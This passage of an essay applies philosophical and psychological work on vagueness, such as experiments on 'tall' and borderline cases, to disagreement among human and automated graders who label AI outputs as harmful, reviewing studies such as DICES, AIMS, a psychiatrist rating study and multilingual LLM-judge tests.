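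*The Psychology of Vagueness*, by Alxatib and Pelletier, describes questionnaires that 652 students at Italian universities completed. One group gave the smallest height at which it is true to call a man "tall", and another gave the greatest height at which it is false. In the first study, the averages were 178 cm and 167 cm, a gap of 11 cm. The students left similar gaps for other words, such as "old".

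The gap is compatible with a single sharp boundary if, as Bonini and colleagues proposed, people would rather withhold a word than misapply it. Both groups would then have kept a safe distance from a boundary they couldn't locate.

To support this explanation, Bonini and colleagues asked students about expressions that seem to have a precise but unfamiliar boundary, such as "average height among 30-year-old Italians". *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, by Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, reproduces the results: the smallest height that is at least average was 171 cm, and the greatest height below average was 150 cm. Since the students left a gap here too, the researchers concluded that people represent vague words in the same way as precise words with unknown boundaries.

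Alxatib and Pelletier reply that supervaluationists predict the gap just as well. If the permitted thresholds run from 8 to 14, a supervaluationist would name joke 14 as the mildest harmful joke and joke 7 as the nastiest acceptable one. A cautious epistemicist could give the same answers.

Serchuk and colleagues object that the question assumes there is a smallest height at which a man is tall, which many theories of vagueness deny. When they gave a revised version to Canadian students, some left it blank and others wrote that it was absurd. The original wording was also ambiguous. The instructions were to give the smallest height that makes a man tall, but any height that is enough would correctly complete the sentence with the blank, so someone who thinks 170 cm is enough could truthfully write 180.

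With the original wording, the Canadian students' average lower limit for "tall" was 182 cm and their average upper limit for "not tall" was 177 cm, which still left a gap. When the question asked only for the smallest or greatest height, the averages were 167 cm and 174 cm, so the two ranges overlapped, as if men between those heights were both tall and not tall. The gaps for "old" and "long" disappeared.

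The result from the reworded version is not very reliable either. The heights given by the second group had a standard deviation of 68 cm, so some students must have given absurd answers or misread the question. Serchuk and colleagues don't use the result to support any theory, and they argue that nearly every theory could explain a gap, an overlap or neither. They also doubt that "average height" is precise in ordinary use. Someone who has just read that the average Italian is 177.75 cm tall might still describe a man of 176.15 cm as average height.

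In another experiment, they told 350 students about someone who was between clear cases of "rich" and clear cases of "non-rich", or the equivalent for "heavy", and gave them six options for classifying statements such as "Susan is rich". Only 12% chose the epistemicist's answer, "true or false, but I don't know which". The most popular answer was "not true, but also not false", with 30%, followed by "partially true and partially false" with 22%, "false" with 20%, "both true and false" with 9% and "true" with 8%.

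Most people evidently don't think of borderline cases the way epistemicists do, though no other theory has majority support either. Epistemicists can accept that ordinary speakers disagree with them, because their theory is about when statements are true.

### "Tall and not tall"

Alxatib and Pelletier ran their own experiment with 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada. The students saw a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches, and marked four sentences about each man as true, false or "can't tell". These were the answers for the middle man, who was 5 feet 11 inches (180 cm) tall:

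| Sentence | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

On the epistemic account, "he is tall" is true if "he is not tall" is false. But 67.1% of the students rejected "he is not tall", while 46.1% accepted "he is tall". Similarly, 44.7% rejected "he is tall", while 25.0% accepted "he is not tall". Alxatib and Pelletier take this to support truth-value gaps, because people can consistently reject both statements if neither is true.

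An epistemicist would again appeal to caution, but cautious students could have chosen "can't tell", and fewer than 10% did so for either sentence. A referee for the paper suggested that people avoid this answer because it sounds like giving up, which is close to Dorr's point about "I don't know".

Truth-value gaps alone don't explain why 44.7% of students accepted "tall and not tall", since supervaluationists count that sentence as false. Few students can have accepted it because they accepted both halves, since only 3.9% marked both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" as true. About a third of those who accepted the full sentence rejected both halves.

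Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that "tall" has two readings. On the strong reading, a man is tall only if he counts as tall on every permitted threshold, and on the weak reading, one permitted threshold is enough. Listeners normally prefer the strong reading because it is more informative. But nobody could be "tall and not tall" if both parts had the strong reading, so listeners take the phrase to mean that the man is tall on some permitted thresholds and not on others. If this is right, a grader who calls joke 10 "harmful and not harmful" is describing it as borderline, without contradiction.

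In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) found similar behaviour with distances. He showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of a circle and a square, from far apart to touching. For each pair, the students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a sentence such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square". About half the students (76) agreed most with the sentence for pairs in the middle of the series. We would expect people who reject all contradictions to give every pair the lowest rating, but only 14 students did.

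The ratings are a problem for degree theorists. On the usual version of their theory, such a sentence is never more than half true, so agreement should peak near 4, the midpoint of the scale. The highest average rating for any pair was 4.1, but only because different students gave their highest ratings to different pairs. The average of each student's highest rating was 5.3, and more than half gave at least one pair a 6 or 7. A degree theorist could reply that people sometimes choose 7 to express agreement with a half-truth, but would then need another way to measure degrees of truth.

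An experiment on the heap paradox partly supports degree theory. Serchuk and colleagues asked 243 students to rank different ways of expressing the vagueness of "heap" or "rich". The conditional version says that if some number of grains is a heap, one grain fewer is too. Degree theory treats this as truer than a denial that the first is a heap and the second isn't, and 63% found it more persuasive. But degree theory also treats the denial and an "either ... or" version as equally true, while 67% found the denial more persuasive.

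Ripley also tested whether people change the meaning of "near" halfway through the sentence. Some of his students read "The circle both is and isn't near the square", which uses "near" only once, and they agreed just as strongly. This makes it hard to compare "near" to "you", which can refer to two people in one sentence only if the speaker uses it twice.

Ripley thinks two explanations are the best. People may change their standard while they consider the sentence, as a grader's threshold might drift between jokes. Or some contradictions may be true, a view Ripley defends elsewhere, but anyone who holds it has to explain why the students didn't agree more strongly.

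The format of the experiment makes a large difference. When Serchuk and colleagues asked participants about "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich" or its "heavy" equivalent, 19% called it true and 56% called it false. Unlike Alxatib and Pelletier's participants, who saw a borderline case and had three answers to choose from, theirs read a description of one and had six. Serchuk and colleagues also criticise Alxatib and Pelletier for reporting a significance test for only one comparison.

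But in their own results, 39% of the students called statements of the form "Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich" false, and only 32% called them true. Epistemicists and supervaluationists both hold that such statements are trivially true, so they have to explain why so many competent speakers reject them. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe suggests that people hear the sentence as "either Susan is definitely rich or she is definitely not rich", which would be false.

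### Going through a series in order

The order in which people see items may also affect where they draw the line. Serchuk and colleagues mention that Diana Raffman found hysteresis in colour judgements, meaning that people switch from one colour word to another at different points depending on which direction they go through the series.

Suppose a grader reads upwards from joke 0 and first says "harmful" at joke 12. Reading downwards from joke 20, she says "harmful" for every joke down to and including joke 9. She has then given jokes 9, 10 and 11 both labels. As with a drifting threshold, an epistemicist would say she mislabelled each of them once, while Raffman could accept both labels.

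Showing each grader the jokes in a different random order would at least keep a single order from biasing all the labels the same way. We would need an experiment on jokes or similar texts to learn whether the effect is as strong for them as for colours.

### From "fruit" and "tall" to "harmful"

No participants in these experiments were asked whether an output was harmful. Nearly all were students, and they had no policy to apply or record of earlier rulings to consult. Training and shared examples might make graders more consistent than people classifying olives, or might just move everyone's threshold.

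The belief statements in Hampton and colleagues' third experiment come closest to harm labels. They include "Abortion is acceptable" and "The death penalty is wrong", along with religious and factual claims, such as that heaven and hell exist or that the London Underground is safe. The researchers chose the 30 statements informally and tested them only once. They are less confident about this result than about their results for categories.

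Uncertainty about beliefs was also steadier than uncertainty about categories. Students repeated 77% of their "unsure" answers about beliefs, whereas they would have repeated about 31% if their second answers had been unrelated to their first. For categories in the second experiment, the figures were 54% and 22%. Perhaps the students had already thought about issues such as abortion and remembered being undecided. Graders seeing an output for the first time have no earlier opinion of it to remember, so their uncertainty may be more like the students' uncertainty about categories.

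Alxatib and Pelletier study only words with a single dimension and set aside words like "religion", so their results apply better to the joke series than to real outputs. The findings about everyday categories are a better guide to real outputs, where graders may differ in their criteria as well as their cut-offs.

The effects of wording probably carry over to harmfulness labelling, since they depend less on the subject matter. When Serchuk and colleagues asked separate groups how tall a man could be without counting as "tall" or as "definitely tall", the averages were 176 cm and 182 cm. Égré (2017), in *Vague judgment*, similarly models "clearly tall" as a shift in the criterion a person applies to a noisy impression of height. A policy that tells graders to mark only "clearly harmful" outputs should therefore lower the share of outputs marked harmful. But if Hampton and colleagues' results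 for categories apply to harm, it won't make the graders more consistent.

Hampton and colleagues expect an exception to their finding when people know nothing relevant. In that case "unsure" answers should be stable even for questions about categories and ethics, such as whether euglena, a single-celled organism, is an animal. A grader who reads instructions for an unfamiliar chemical process should therefore keep answering "unsure" until an expert tells her what the process does. She already understands joke 10, so her "unsure" about it is more likely to change from one week to the next, and an expert's facts would not settle it. An evaluator who offers a single "unsure" button cannot tell these two kinds of answer apart.

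## Why human graders disagree about harmful outputs

The participants in those experiments classified olives and tall men without a policy. Graders who label model outputs usually have a policy to follow, which gives them more ways to disagree.

Suppose again that Ana labels joke 10 harmful and Ben labels it not harmful. One of them may have made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button or grading the user's request instead of the joke. The instructions may also be unclear. If the policy doesn't say whether to consider Martin's likely reaction or only the wording, Ana may do one and Ben the other. Or their values may differ. Ana may put a colleague's dignity above the team's amusement, while Ben may think people should be free to tease each other roughly. Finally, they may agree about all of this and still be unable to tell whether joke 10 is nasty enough to count as harmful, because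 the threshold is unsettled.

Only an unsettled threshold makes joke 10 borderline in the sense that epistemicists and their opponents dispute. Graders can correct slips by checking their work, and a policy writer can clarify the instructions by adding a sentence. A difference in values may remain after both fixes, but it needn't leave anyone in doubt. If Ana finds joke 10 clearly harmful and Ben finds it clearly acceptable, they disagree morally about a case that neither considers borderline.

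In practice, values and thresholds are hard to separate. Ana may draw her line at joke 9 because she cares so much about dignity. Asking both graders how confident they are would help, because a grader with a firm moral view of joke 10 should feel sure of her label, while one who simply has to draw the line somewhere should hesitate.

### Learning a grader's rule from her labels

Asking graders for their reasons takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead infers a simple rule, called an Annotator Policy Model, from each grader's labels. The goal is to distinguish three causes of disagreement: operational failures (slips), policy ambiguity (unclear instructions) and value pluralism (differing values).

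To build a vocabulary, the researchers had GPT-4o list the safety-related words and phrases in BeaverTails, a public set of prompts and responses. They then removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest into 483 concepts, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". An embedding model, which represents meanings as numbers so that a computer can compare them, picked out about ten of these concepts in each text. Each text became a row of 483 ones and zeros.

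The next step was to fit a rule to one grader's labels. One kind of rule adds up evidence:

probability of "unsafe" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁c₁ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃))

Each c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, each w is the weight the grader seems to give the concept, and b is a starting value. No weight can be negative, because the researchers assume that graders call a text unsafe for what it contains and otherwise treat it as safe. The other kind of rule is a list of conditions, any one of which is enough for the grader to call a text unsafe. When GPT-4o served as a grader, its list included weaponry, explosives and the combination of "substances" with "drug consumption methods".

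Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five automated graders. On texts not used to fit the rules, the rules predicted between 71% and 83% of the labels correctly, depending on the grader, the dataset and the kind of rule. Some results therefore fell short of the "more than 80%" in the paper's summary. Even with this overall accuracy, the rules could miss many unsafe texts. For one small grader, the list of conditions identified only 47% of the BeaverTails texts that the grader had labelled unsafe.

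Two further tests were more encouraging. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. As expected, neither run's rule relied on concepts from the topic treated as safe. The researchers also edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a rule relied on, for example by changing instructions for posting a bomb to ones for posting a gift. In most cases the grader's new label matched the rule's new prediction, although some edits only added a note that the text was fictional.

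These tests show that the method can detect a large difference in subject matter, such as the whole topics Alice and Bob disagree about. Neighbouring versions of the joke differ by only one phrase.

### What the rules show about people

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to DICES, a 2023 dataset by Lora Aroyo and colleagues of conversations between users and a language model. DICES has an unusually large number of raters per item. In the part that Oesterling and colleagues used, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations, and safety experts supplied a gold label. The users were trying to provoke the model, but the graders were supposed to judge only its response.

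For DICES, the researchers used a shorter list of 54 concepts, some of which describe what the user or the model is doing, such as "model: changing the subject". They compared each grader's rule with a rule fitted to the gold labels and looked for conditions that appeared only in the grader's rule.

Some graders called a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the model responded well. The researchers count this as a slip. Other graders objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and some objected to friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such responses safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so the researchers attribute these disagreements to unclear instructions.

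Researchers fitted rules to the majority labels of demographic groups to look for differences in values. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The model later responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials labelled this unsafe, while older graders were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the model suggested tea for a cough, which could be read as medical advice. College-educated graders labelled this unsafe, while graders with no more than a high-school education labelled it safe.

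The researchers also looked at conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and counted how many met a condition found only in the stricter group's rule. They report that such conditions consistently helped identify these conversations. Some success is expected, because the researchers had fitted each group's rule to that group's labels. They do not claim that group membership causes people to hold particular values.

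Labels alone cannot show which of these causes produced a disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their rules identify what graders disagree about but not why, and that clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. A grader who objects to a change of subject may be guessing what the policy requires, or she may be convinced that a model must correct falsehoods. A grader who marks a conversation unsafe because of the user seems to have misread the task, but she may believe that a model shouldn't stay friendly with such a user.

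### Is there room for vagueness?

None of the three causes of disagreement is an unsettled threshold. Policy ambiguity comes closest, but the researchers' example is a ban on "offensive language" that leaves open whether someone may quote such language for teaching. The policy's author could settle that question in one sentence, and could also tell graders that changing the subject is acceptable but going along with the user is not.

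Even after such a ruling, responses to the believer in a flat Earth could change the subject immediately, after one friendly sentence, after two, and so on up to twenty. Graders who accept the ruling would still have to decide how many friendly sentences amount to going along with the user.

The method is also badly suited to finding differences in thresholds, because it treats each concept as either present or absent. Suppose the software detects "harassment or insults", a concept on the DICES list, from joke 9 onwards, and no other concept distinguishes the jokes. If Ana's threshold is 9 and Ben's is 12, the best rule for both of them is that harassment or insults make a joke unsafe. This rule predicts all 21 of Ana's labels and 18 of Ben's, or 86%. Comparing their rules would show no difference between them, and Ben's labels for jokes 9, 10 and 11 would look like noise.

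Oesterling and colleagues want the concepts to be factual, so that only the graders' rules involve interpretation. But whether a joke contains an insult can itself be a matter of interpretation. For DICES, a language model labelled each concept as present or absent, which imposed a sharp boundary on such cases before the researchers fitted any grader's rule. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of the disagreement in DICES comes from unsettled thresholds.

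### How far apart graders are when they disagree

A scale with more than two points gives some indication of why graders disagree. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six university students labelled difficult prompts for a dataset called AIMS. They judged users' requests rather than models' outputs, and chose between "Completely Safe", "Uncertain Safe", "Uncertain Harmful" and "Completely Harmful".

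Two or more students labelled 225 of the prompts, which gives 945 pairs of labels. Both students chose "Completely Harmful" in 23.9% of the pairs and "Completely Safe" in 15.6%. When two students disagreed, their labels were usually one step apart. After the researchers merged the four labels into two, Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

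Ferrao and colleagues say that disagreements typically fall between neighbouring categories rather than across the boundary between safe and harmful. But "Uncertain Safe" and "Uncertain Harmful" are neighbouring categories on opposite sides of that boundary, so a disagreement of one step can also cross it. The kappa of 0.55 suggests that students often disagreed across it. If they used "safe" and "harmful" about equally often, they agreed in about 77.5% of the pairs (0.5 + 0.55 × 0.5). In the other 22.5% or so, one student considered the prompt safe and the other harmful.

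Even so, small disagreements fit unsettled thresholds better than they fit a clash of values. If the students had mostly disagreed on principle, we would expect more pairs in which one was certain that a prompt was safe and the other was certain that it was harmful. But small errors in reading the prompts would also produce small disagreements.

The choice of prompts also limits the result. The researchers trained three classifiers and kept only prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. We can't infer from this sample how often graders would disagree on an ordinary test set. The sample may also underrepresent clashes of values, because it excludes prompts that scored outside this range, even if people hold firm and opposite views about them.

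Some of the hardest prompts may be missing too. Students could flag a prompt for removal if it was nonsensical or too ambiguous, or if they didn't want to label it. The researchers discarded 11.4% of the original labels, mostly because of these flags.

A prompt can be difficult for a classifier without being a borderline case of "harmful". In the original data, 70.1% of the selected prompts were marked as adversarial, which often means that the request is disguised. One describes a fictional master poison-maker and asks how to become an apprentice. A grader who wonders whether the story hides a real request about poison is unsure what the user wants, which is a question of fact. The students also changed an original "safe" label to "harmful" more often for adversarial prompts (18.7%) than for others (7.0%), so disguised intentions probably explain part of the disagreement.

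### Three psychiatrists

Evaluators often hope that experts can settle cases that other graders cannot. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, focusing on mental health, where a bad response can lead to a death. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, produced 360 responses.

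Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute training session with practice ratings. Each then scored every response on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the results for five of the qualities.

| Quality | Reliability | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
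| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the responses rather than differences between raters or error. Across all eight qualities it was 0.269, and anything below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. The figures for harm are low partly because most responses scored near the safe end of the scale, which left few differences for the psychiatrists to agree about.

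The raters disagreed very consistently about boundaries, meaning how clearly a response explains the model's role and limits. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In an interview, Rater C said a response earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

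Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict between two defensible views of what an AI should do, and think no further training would resolve it. They may be right about the psychiatrists' convictions, but the rubric was also unclear. It describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as clearly stating the model's role and recommending professional care when needed. A response that recommends professional care without mentioning that it comes from an AI meets part of each description. The researchers could have written a rule for such responses, so this disagreement is weak evidence about vagueness.

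Averaging scores can misrepresent what the raters think. If two psychiatrists, Rater A and Rater C, give a response 4 and 2, the average is 3, which in the rubric means a partial disclaimer in a slightly bossy response. Neither psychiatrist thinks that describes the response.

Jafari and colleagues take Rater C's high harm scores as a sign that this psychiatrist saw the most danger, but in their rubric a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. By the rubric, Rater C was the strictest about disclaimers and the most lenient about harm. Unless Rater C mistakenly read the scale upside down, we cannot rank the three psychiatrists in a single order from lenient to strict. They resemble the people who disagree about whether chess and hiking are sports because they use different criteria for "sport".

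The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations, where their scores lay on average 0.60 points from the mean, than about responses that might punish ADHD behaviour, where the average was 0.46. The difference is modest, but we would expect the opposite if experts agreed most where the stakes were highest.

The psychiatrists probably disagreed partly because they lacked facts. They saw a single message and a single response, with no patient history and no knowledge of what happened next. One said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Another pointed out that psychiatrists are poor at predicting suicide, and Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted it only marginally better than chance. Much of the disagreement about harm may therefore be about the effects of a response rather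 than where the threshold for harm lies.

The psychiatrists also weighed those effects differently. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B worried that a safe but cold response would drive a person away from seeking help, and Rater C emphasised the user's culture. Psychiatric training helps a grader foresee that a cold response may end the conversation, but it doesn't determine how much this should count against an otherwise safe response.

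These results are compatible with the view that outcomes fix the boundary of "harmful" and that experts could find it if they followed real users for long enough. Williamson would not expect psychiatrists to find it even then, since they use the word "harmful" like everyone else. The study therefore doesn't refute the epistemic account, but it does count against treating one expert's verdict as the true label. The researchers acknowledge that three psychiatrists trained in the United States are too few to show how often experts disagree. Experts can still recognise a clearly dangerous response that other graders would miss, which was why MLCommons wanted psychiatrists to annotate responses about self-harm.

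### How graders explain unclear cases

Written comments give a closer view of graders' reasoning. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 comments from a study in which 637 people graded 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. A third of the graders left no comments, so the analysis over-represents those more inclined to comment.

One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Graders marked the image violent 28 times and not harmful four times. One comment described a man covered in blood. Others pointed out that the prompt specified paint, but that people who saw the image without the prompt would think it was blood. The graders could all see the same red liquid, but they had to decide whether to judge the image as it would look to someone who knew the prompt or to someone who didn't. The instructions could have specified which.

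The graders also had to decide whose harm mattered. On a scale from 0 to 4, men gave the images an average of 0.77 for harm to themselves and 1.13 for harm to others, while women gave 0.98 and 1.21. If an evaluator asks only whether an image is harmful, one grader may report her own reaction while another predicts how other people would react, so they could give different labels even if they agreed about both kinds of harm.

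Many of the image graders judged the prompt as well as the image, although they were instructed to concentrate on the image. One wrote that the image was harmless but the prompt definitely wasn't. Oesterling and colleagues classify the same behaviour in DICES as a slip. Since it appeared in both studies, and at least some of the image graders clearly understood the difference, carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. People may find it unnatural to judge a reply without considering the request.

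Graders can also agree that an output is harmful but give different reasons. For an image of a secretary sitting on a table, graders chose "sexual" as a reason for harm 19 times and "stereotype" 18 times, and only four answers were "not harmful". An evaluator who kept only the harm label would see near-consensus and miss the different reasons.

Wang and colleagues suggest that many people find nudity a fairly clear-cut harm, while stereotyping feels more like a matter of degree. If so, borderline cases should be more common in some hazard categories than in others. The comments don't establish this, but an evaluator could check it by comparing how often confident, well-informed graders hesitate in each category.

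### What the data leave unmeasured

Epistemicists and their opponents can accept almost everything in these four studies. Both sides expect people to disagree when they grade different things, guess at missing facts or care about different outcomes. So a split vote alone is poor evidence that an output is borderline, and it doesn't show that one grader has misjudged the output. The small disagreements in AIMS are the best sign of unsettled thresholds, but we would expect them whether graders are scattered around a hidden boundary or choosing among permitted thresholds.

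To measure how consistent a grader is, evaluators need to have the same person grade the same item again. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so Jafari and colleagues cannot say how often a psychiatrist would have disagreed with her own earlier score. Rater C's long run of 2s for boundaries suggests a stable standard, and averages of 4.73 and 4.78 for harm are possible only if most of those scores were 5s. But these runs don't show whether Rater C would have made the same few exceptions a second time. The AIMS instructions told students to flag for removal any prompt they had already seen, which discarded the labels needed for this comparison.

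Recording when graders hesitate would also help. The image graders could answer "Unsure" when asked how harmful an image was, but Wang and colleagues left those answers out of their average harm scores. AIMS had two "uncertain" labels, but they didn't distinguish doubt about what the user wanted from doubt about whether the request was bad enough to count as harmful.

Researchers could use the existing DICES labels to test whether some graders are persistently stricter than others. Suppose each conversation had its own probability of an "unsafe" label, the same for every grader, and every label was an independent draw. The share of the 350 conversations that a grader called unsafe would then vary between graders with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 ÷ √350, or 2.7 percentage points. A much wider spread would show that some graders are persistently stricter, but not whether this is due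 to their values, their reading of the policy or their thresholds.

A follow-up experiment could help show whether graders disagreed because the instructions were unclear or because the responses are borderline. The same graders would label the DICES responses that change the subject, then label them again some weeks later. Before the second round, half of them would read a sentence explaining that changing the subject is acceptable. The other half would show how often people change their labels without new instructions. If the graders who read the sentence then agreed about nearly every response, that would show that unclear instructions had caused most of the original disagreement. If they still split over responses that humour the user for a while before moving on, and said they could see the case for either label, the evaluator would have good reason to call those responses borderline.

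## Automated graders on borderline outputs

People seldom have time to grade an output twice, and when they do, they may remember their first label. But an evaluator can submit joke 11 to an automated grader a thousand times, and the language model will grade it each time with no memory of its earlier labels. This makes an automated grader's consistency easy to measure, but interpreting it is harder.

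### How a language model produces a label

The evaluator writes a prompt that contains the policy, the user's request and the output, and asks for a label. The language model computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software turns these scores into probabilities and picks an answer. Suppose the only possible answers are "harmful" and "not harmful", and the score for "harmful" is higher by d. Then

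probability of "harmful" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature, a setting that the evaluator chooses.

Suppose d is −0.2 for joke 10 and 0.2 for joke 11. At a temperature of 1, the grader labels joke 10 harmful 45% of the time and joke 11 harmful 55% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, the figures are 12% and 88%. At 0, the software always picks the answer with the higher score, so the grader never labels joke 10 harmful and always labels joke 11 harmful. The underlying scores are the same at all three temperatures.

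Repeatability at fixed settings is therefore no evidence that "harmful" has a sharp boundary. A program that labelled every joke of more than thirty words harmful would be repeatable too. If one model puts the boundary at joke 9 and another puts it at joke 12, each can repeat its labels indefinitely, but at most one can be right. Consistent labels, whether from a model or a person, are compatible with both an unknown sharp boundary and a fuzzy one.

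At higher temperatures, an automated grader may label the same input differently from one run to the next. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measures this inconsistency across several text-generation tasks. A more demanding test changes something that shouldn't affect the label, such as the language of the output.

### Six automated graders in six languages

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues ran such a test in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (May 2026). They measured whether one automated grader gives the same label to versions of a response that mean the same thing (self-consistency) and whether different graders give the same label to the same response (cross-consistency).

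The researchers used 356 requests based on an existing safety benchmark. Of these, 300 concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 concerned violence, extremism, self-harm and other crimes. The researchers had GPT-4o-Mini answer every request, then translated each request and response into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

Six models graded each response by answering six yes-or-no questions, including whether it was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it contained warnings. The table shows how consistently each model answered the safety question across the six languages. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

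| Automated grader | Advice: agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 94.7% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 100% | undefined | 84.6% | 0.50 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 93.8% | 0.76 |
| Command-A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 94.6% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | 97.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | 95.5% | 0.75 |

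GPT-4o-Mini gave every advice response the same label, evidently "safe", and had written those responses itself. Its labels therefore agreed perfectly across languages, but alpha is undefined because using only one label doesn't show whether a grader can tell responses apart. Command-A's labels were nearly as uniform and agreed 98.7% of the time, but an alpha of 0.09 means that when it labelled a response unsafe in one language, it seldom did so in the others.

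Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that automated graders are more reliable about overt harms such as violence than about advice. The alphas support this, but the violent requests, unlike the requests for advice, mostly led GPT-4o-Mini to refuse or give standard disclaimers. The graders were therefore often judging refusals, which is easier than judging detailed answers about violence and gives little evidence of how they would label a borderline one.

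For the advice responses, the researchers also had GPT-4o-Mini write ten variants of each, for example in a more formal tone or with the verdict at the end. The graders again agreed with themselves about safety in a very high percentage of cases but had much lower alphas. However, some variants changed how strongly the response endorsed the user's plan. "This fund could suit you" and "you should buy this fund" are not equally risky advice, so a grader that labels them differently may be responding to a real difference, as with neighbouring jokes in the series.

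Different graders also disagreed about the same material. Given only the requests, Gemma labelled 13% of the advice requests safe and Llama labelled 81% safe, with the other models in between. No model labelled more than 8% of the violent requests safe. Gemma put most advice requests in a third category, "dual-use", which the researchers consider reasonable.

Claude-Haiku-4.5 was the only grader that labelled most of the advice responses unsafe. Its stated reason was that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields at all. The disagreement therefore resembles the one between the psychiatrists who wanted different disclaimers. A policy writer could settle it by stating whether financial advice is allowed. Until then, we can't tell how many of these responses are borderline cases of "unsafe".

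### Do confident contradictions rule out vagueness?

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (October 2026) argues that models don't recognise which cases are unclear, and that their disagreements are a fault in the models rather than a sign that the cases are ambiguous. The paper is about compliance rules, not harm, but its argument would apply equally to borderline outputs.

A compliance rule can contain several conditions. Code can check some of them, such as whether a company kept its logs for 24 months, but not others, such as whether a disclosure is "adequate". Rhodes had Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B label 832 such conditions as "decidable", if a fixed procedure could settle them, or "judgment", if they required interpretation.

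The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with Cohen's kappa between 0.92 and 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

Rhodes reasons that if the ambiguity were genuine, the models would hedge in similar ways, their doubts would be spread evenly across the rules, and their labels would stay the same after rewording. Instead, the models gave opposite labels, and their disagreements were concentrated between the clear cases. Rewording a condition without changing its meaning made Opus reverse 33% of its borderline labels, compared with 5% for control conditions. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 7%. Rhodes acknowledges that the size of this effect depended on the model and the method of rewording.

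The labels don't show how confident the models were. The instructions didn't allow hedging and the temperature was 0, so a model that gave "decidable" a 55% probability would output the same label as one that gave it 99%. To measure confidence, Rhodes would have needed the models' probabilities, or an option to answer that both labels were reasonable.

Even if the models were sure, their contradicting each other would not rule out vagueness, because people also contradict each other confidently about borderline cases of ordinary vague words such as "tall" and "fruit". Alxatib and Pelletier's students split almost evenly over whether the man of middle height was tall, and few chose "can't tell". A week later, some of Hampton and colleagues' students contradicted their own "100% sure" answers about categories. An epistemicist could say that these people should have been less confident, but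 that criticizes the people and doesn't show that the words aren't vague.

It is also wrong to predict that vagueness would spread doubts evenly. In the joke series, nobody disagrees about joke 0 or joke 20, and disagreement peaks in the middle on every account. If "decidable" were vague, we would expect to find disagreement there. There is good reason to think "decidable" is vague, since its definition excludes any procedure that involves interpretation or weighing degrees, and both of those come in degrees.

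The paper's counts for GPT-4o and Llama fit this explanation well. Of the 231 conditions, GPT-4o labelled 41 decidable and Llama labelled 145 decidable, including all but two of GPT-4o's 41. In 106 of their 108 disagreements, therefore, Llama gave the "decidable" label. Kappa for the pair is only 0.20, yet the models seem to rank the conditions similarly but use different thresholds. Ana and Ben would produce the same pattern with thresholds of 9 and 12.

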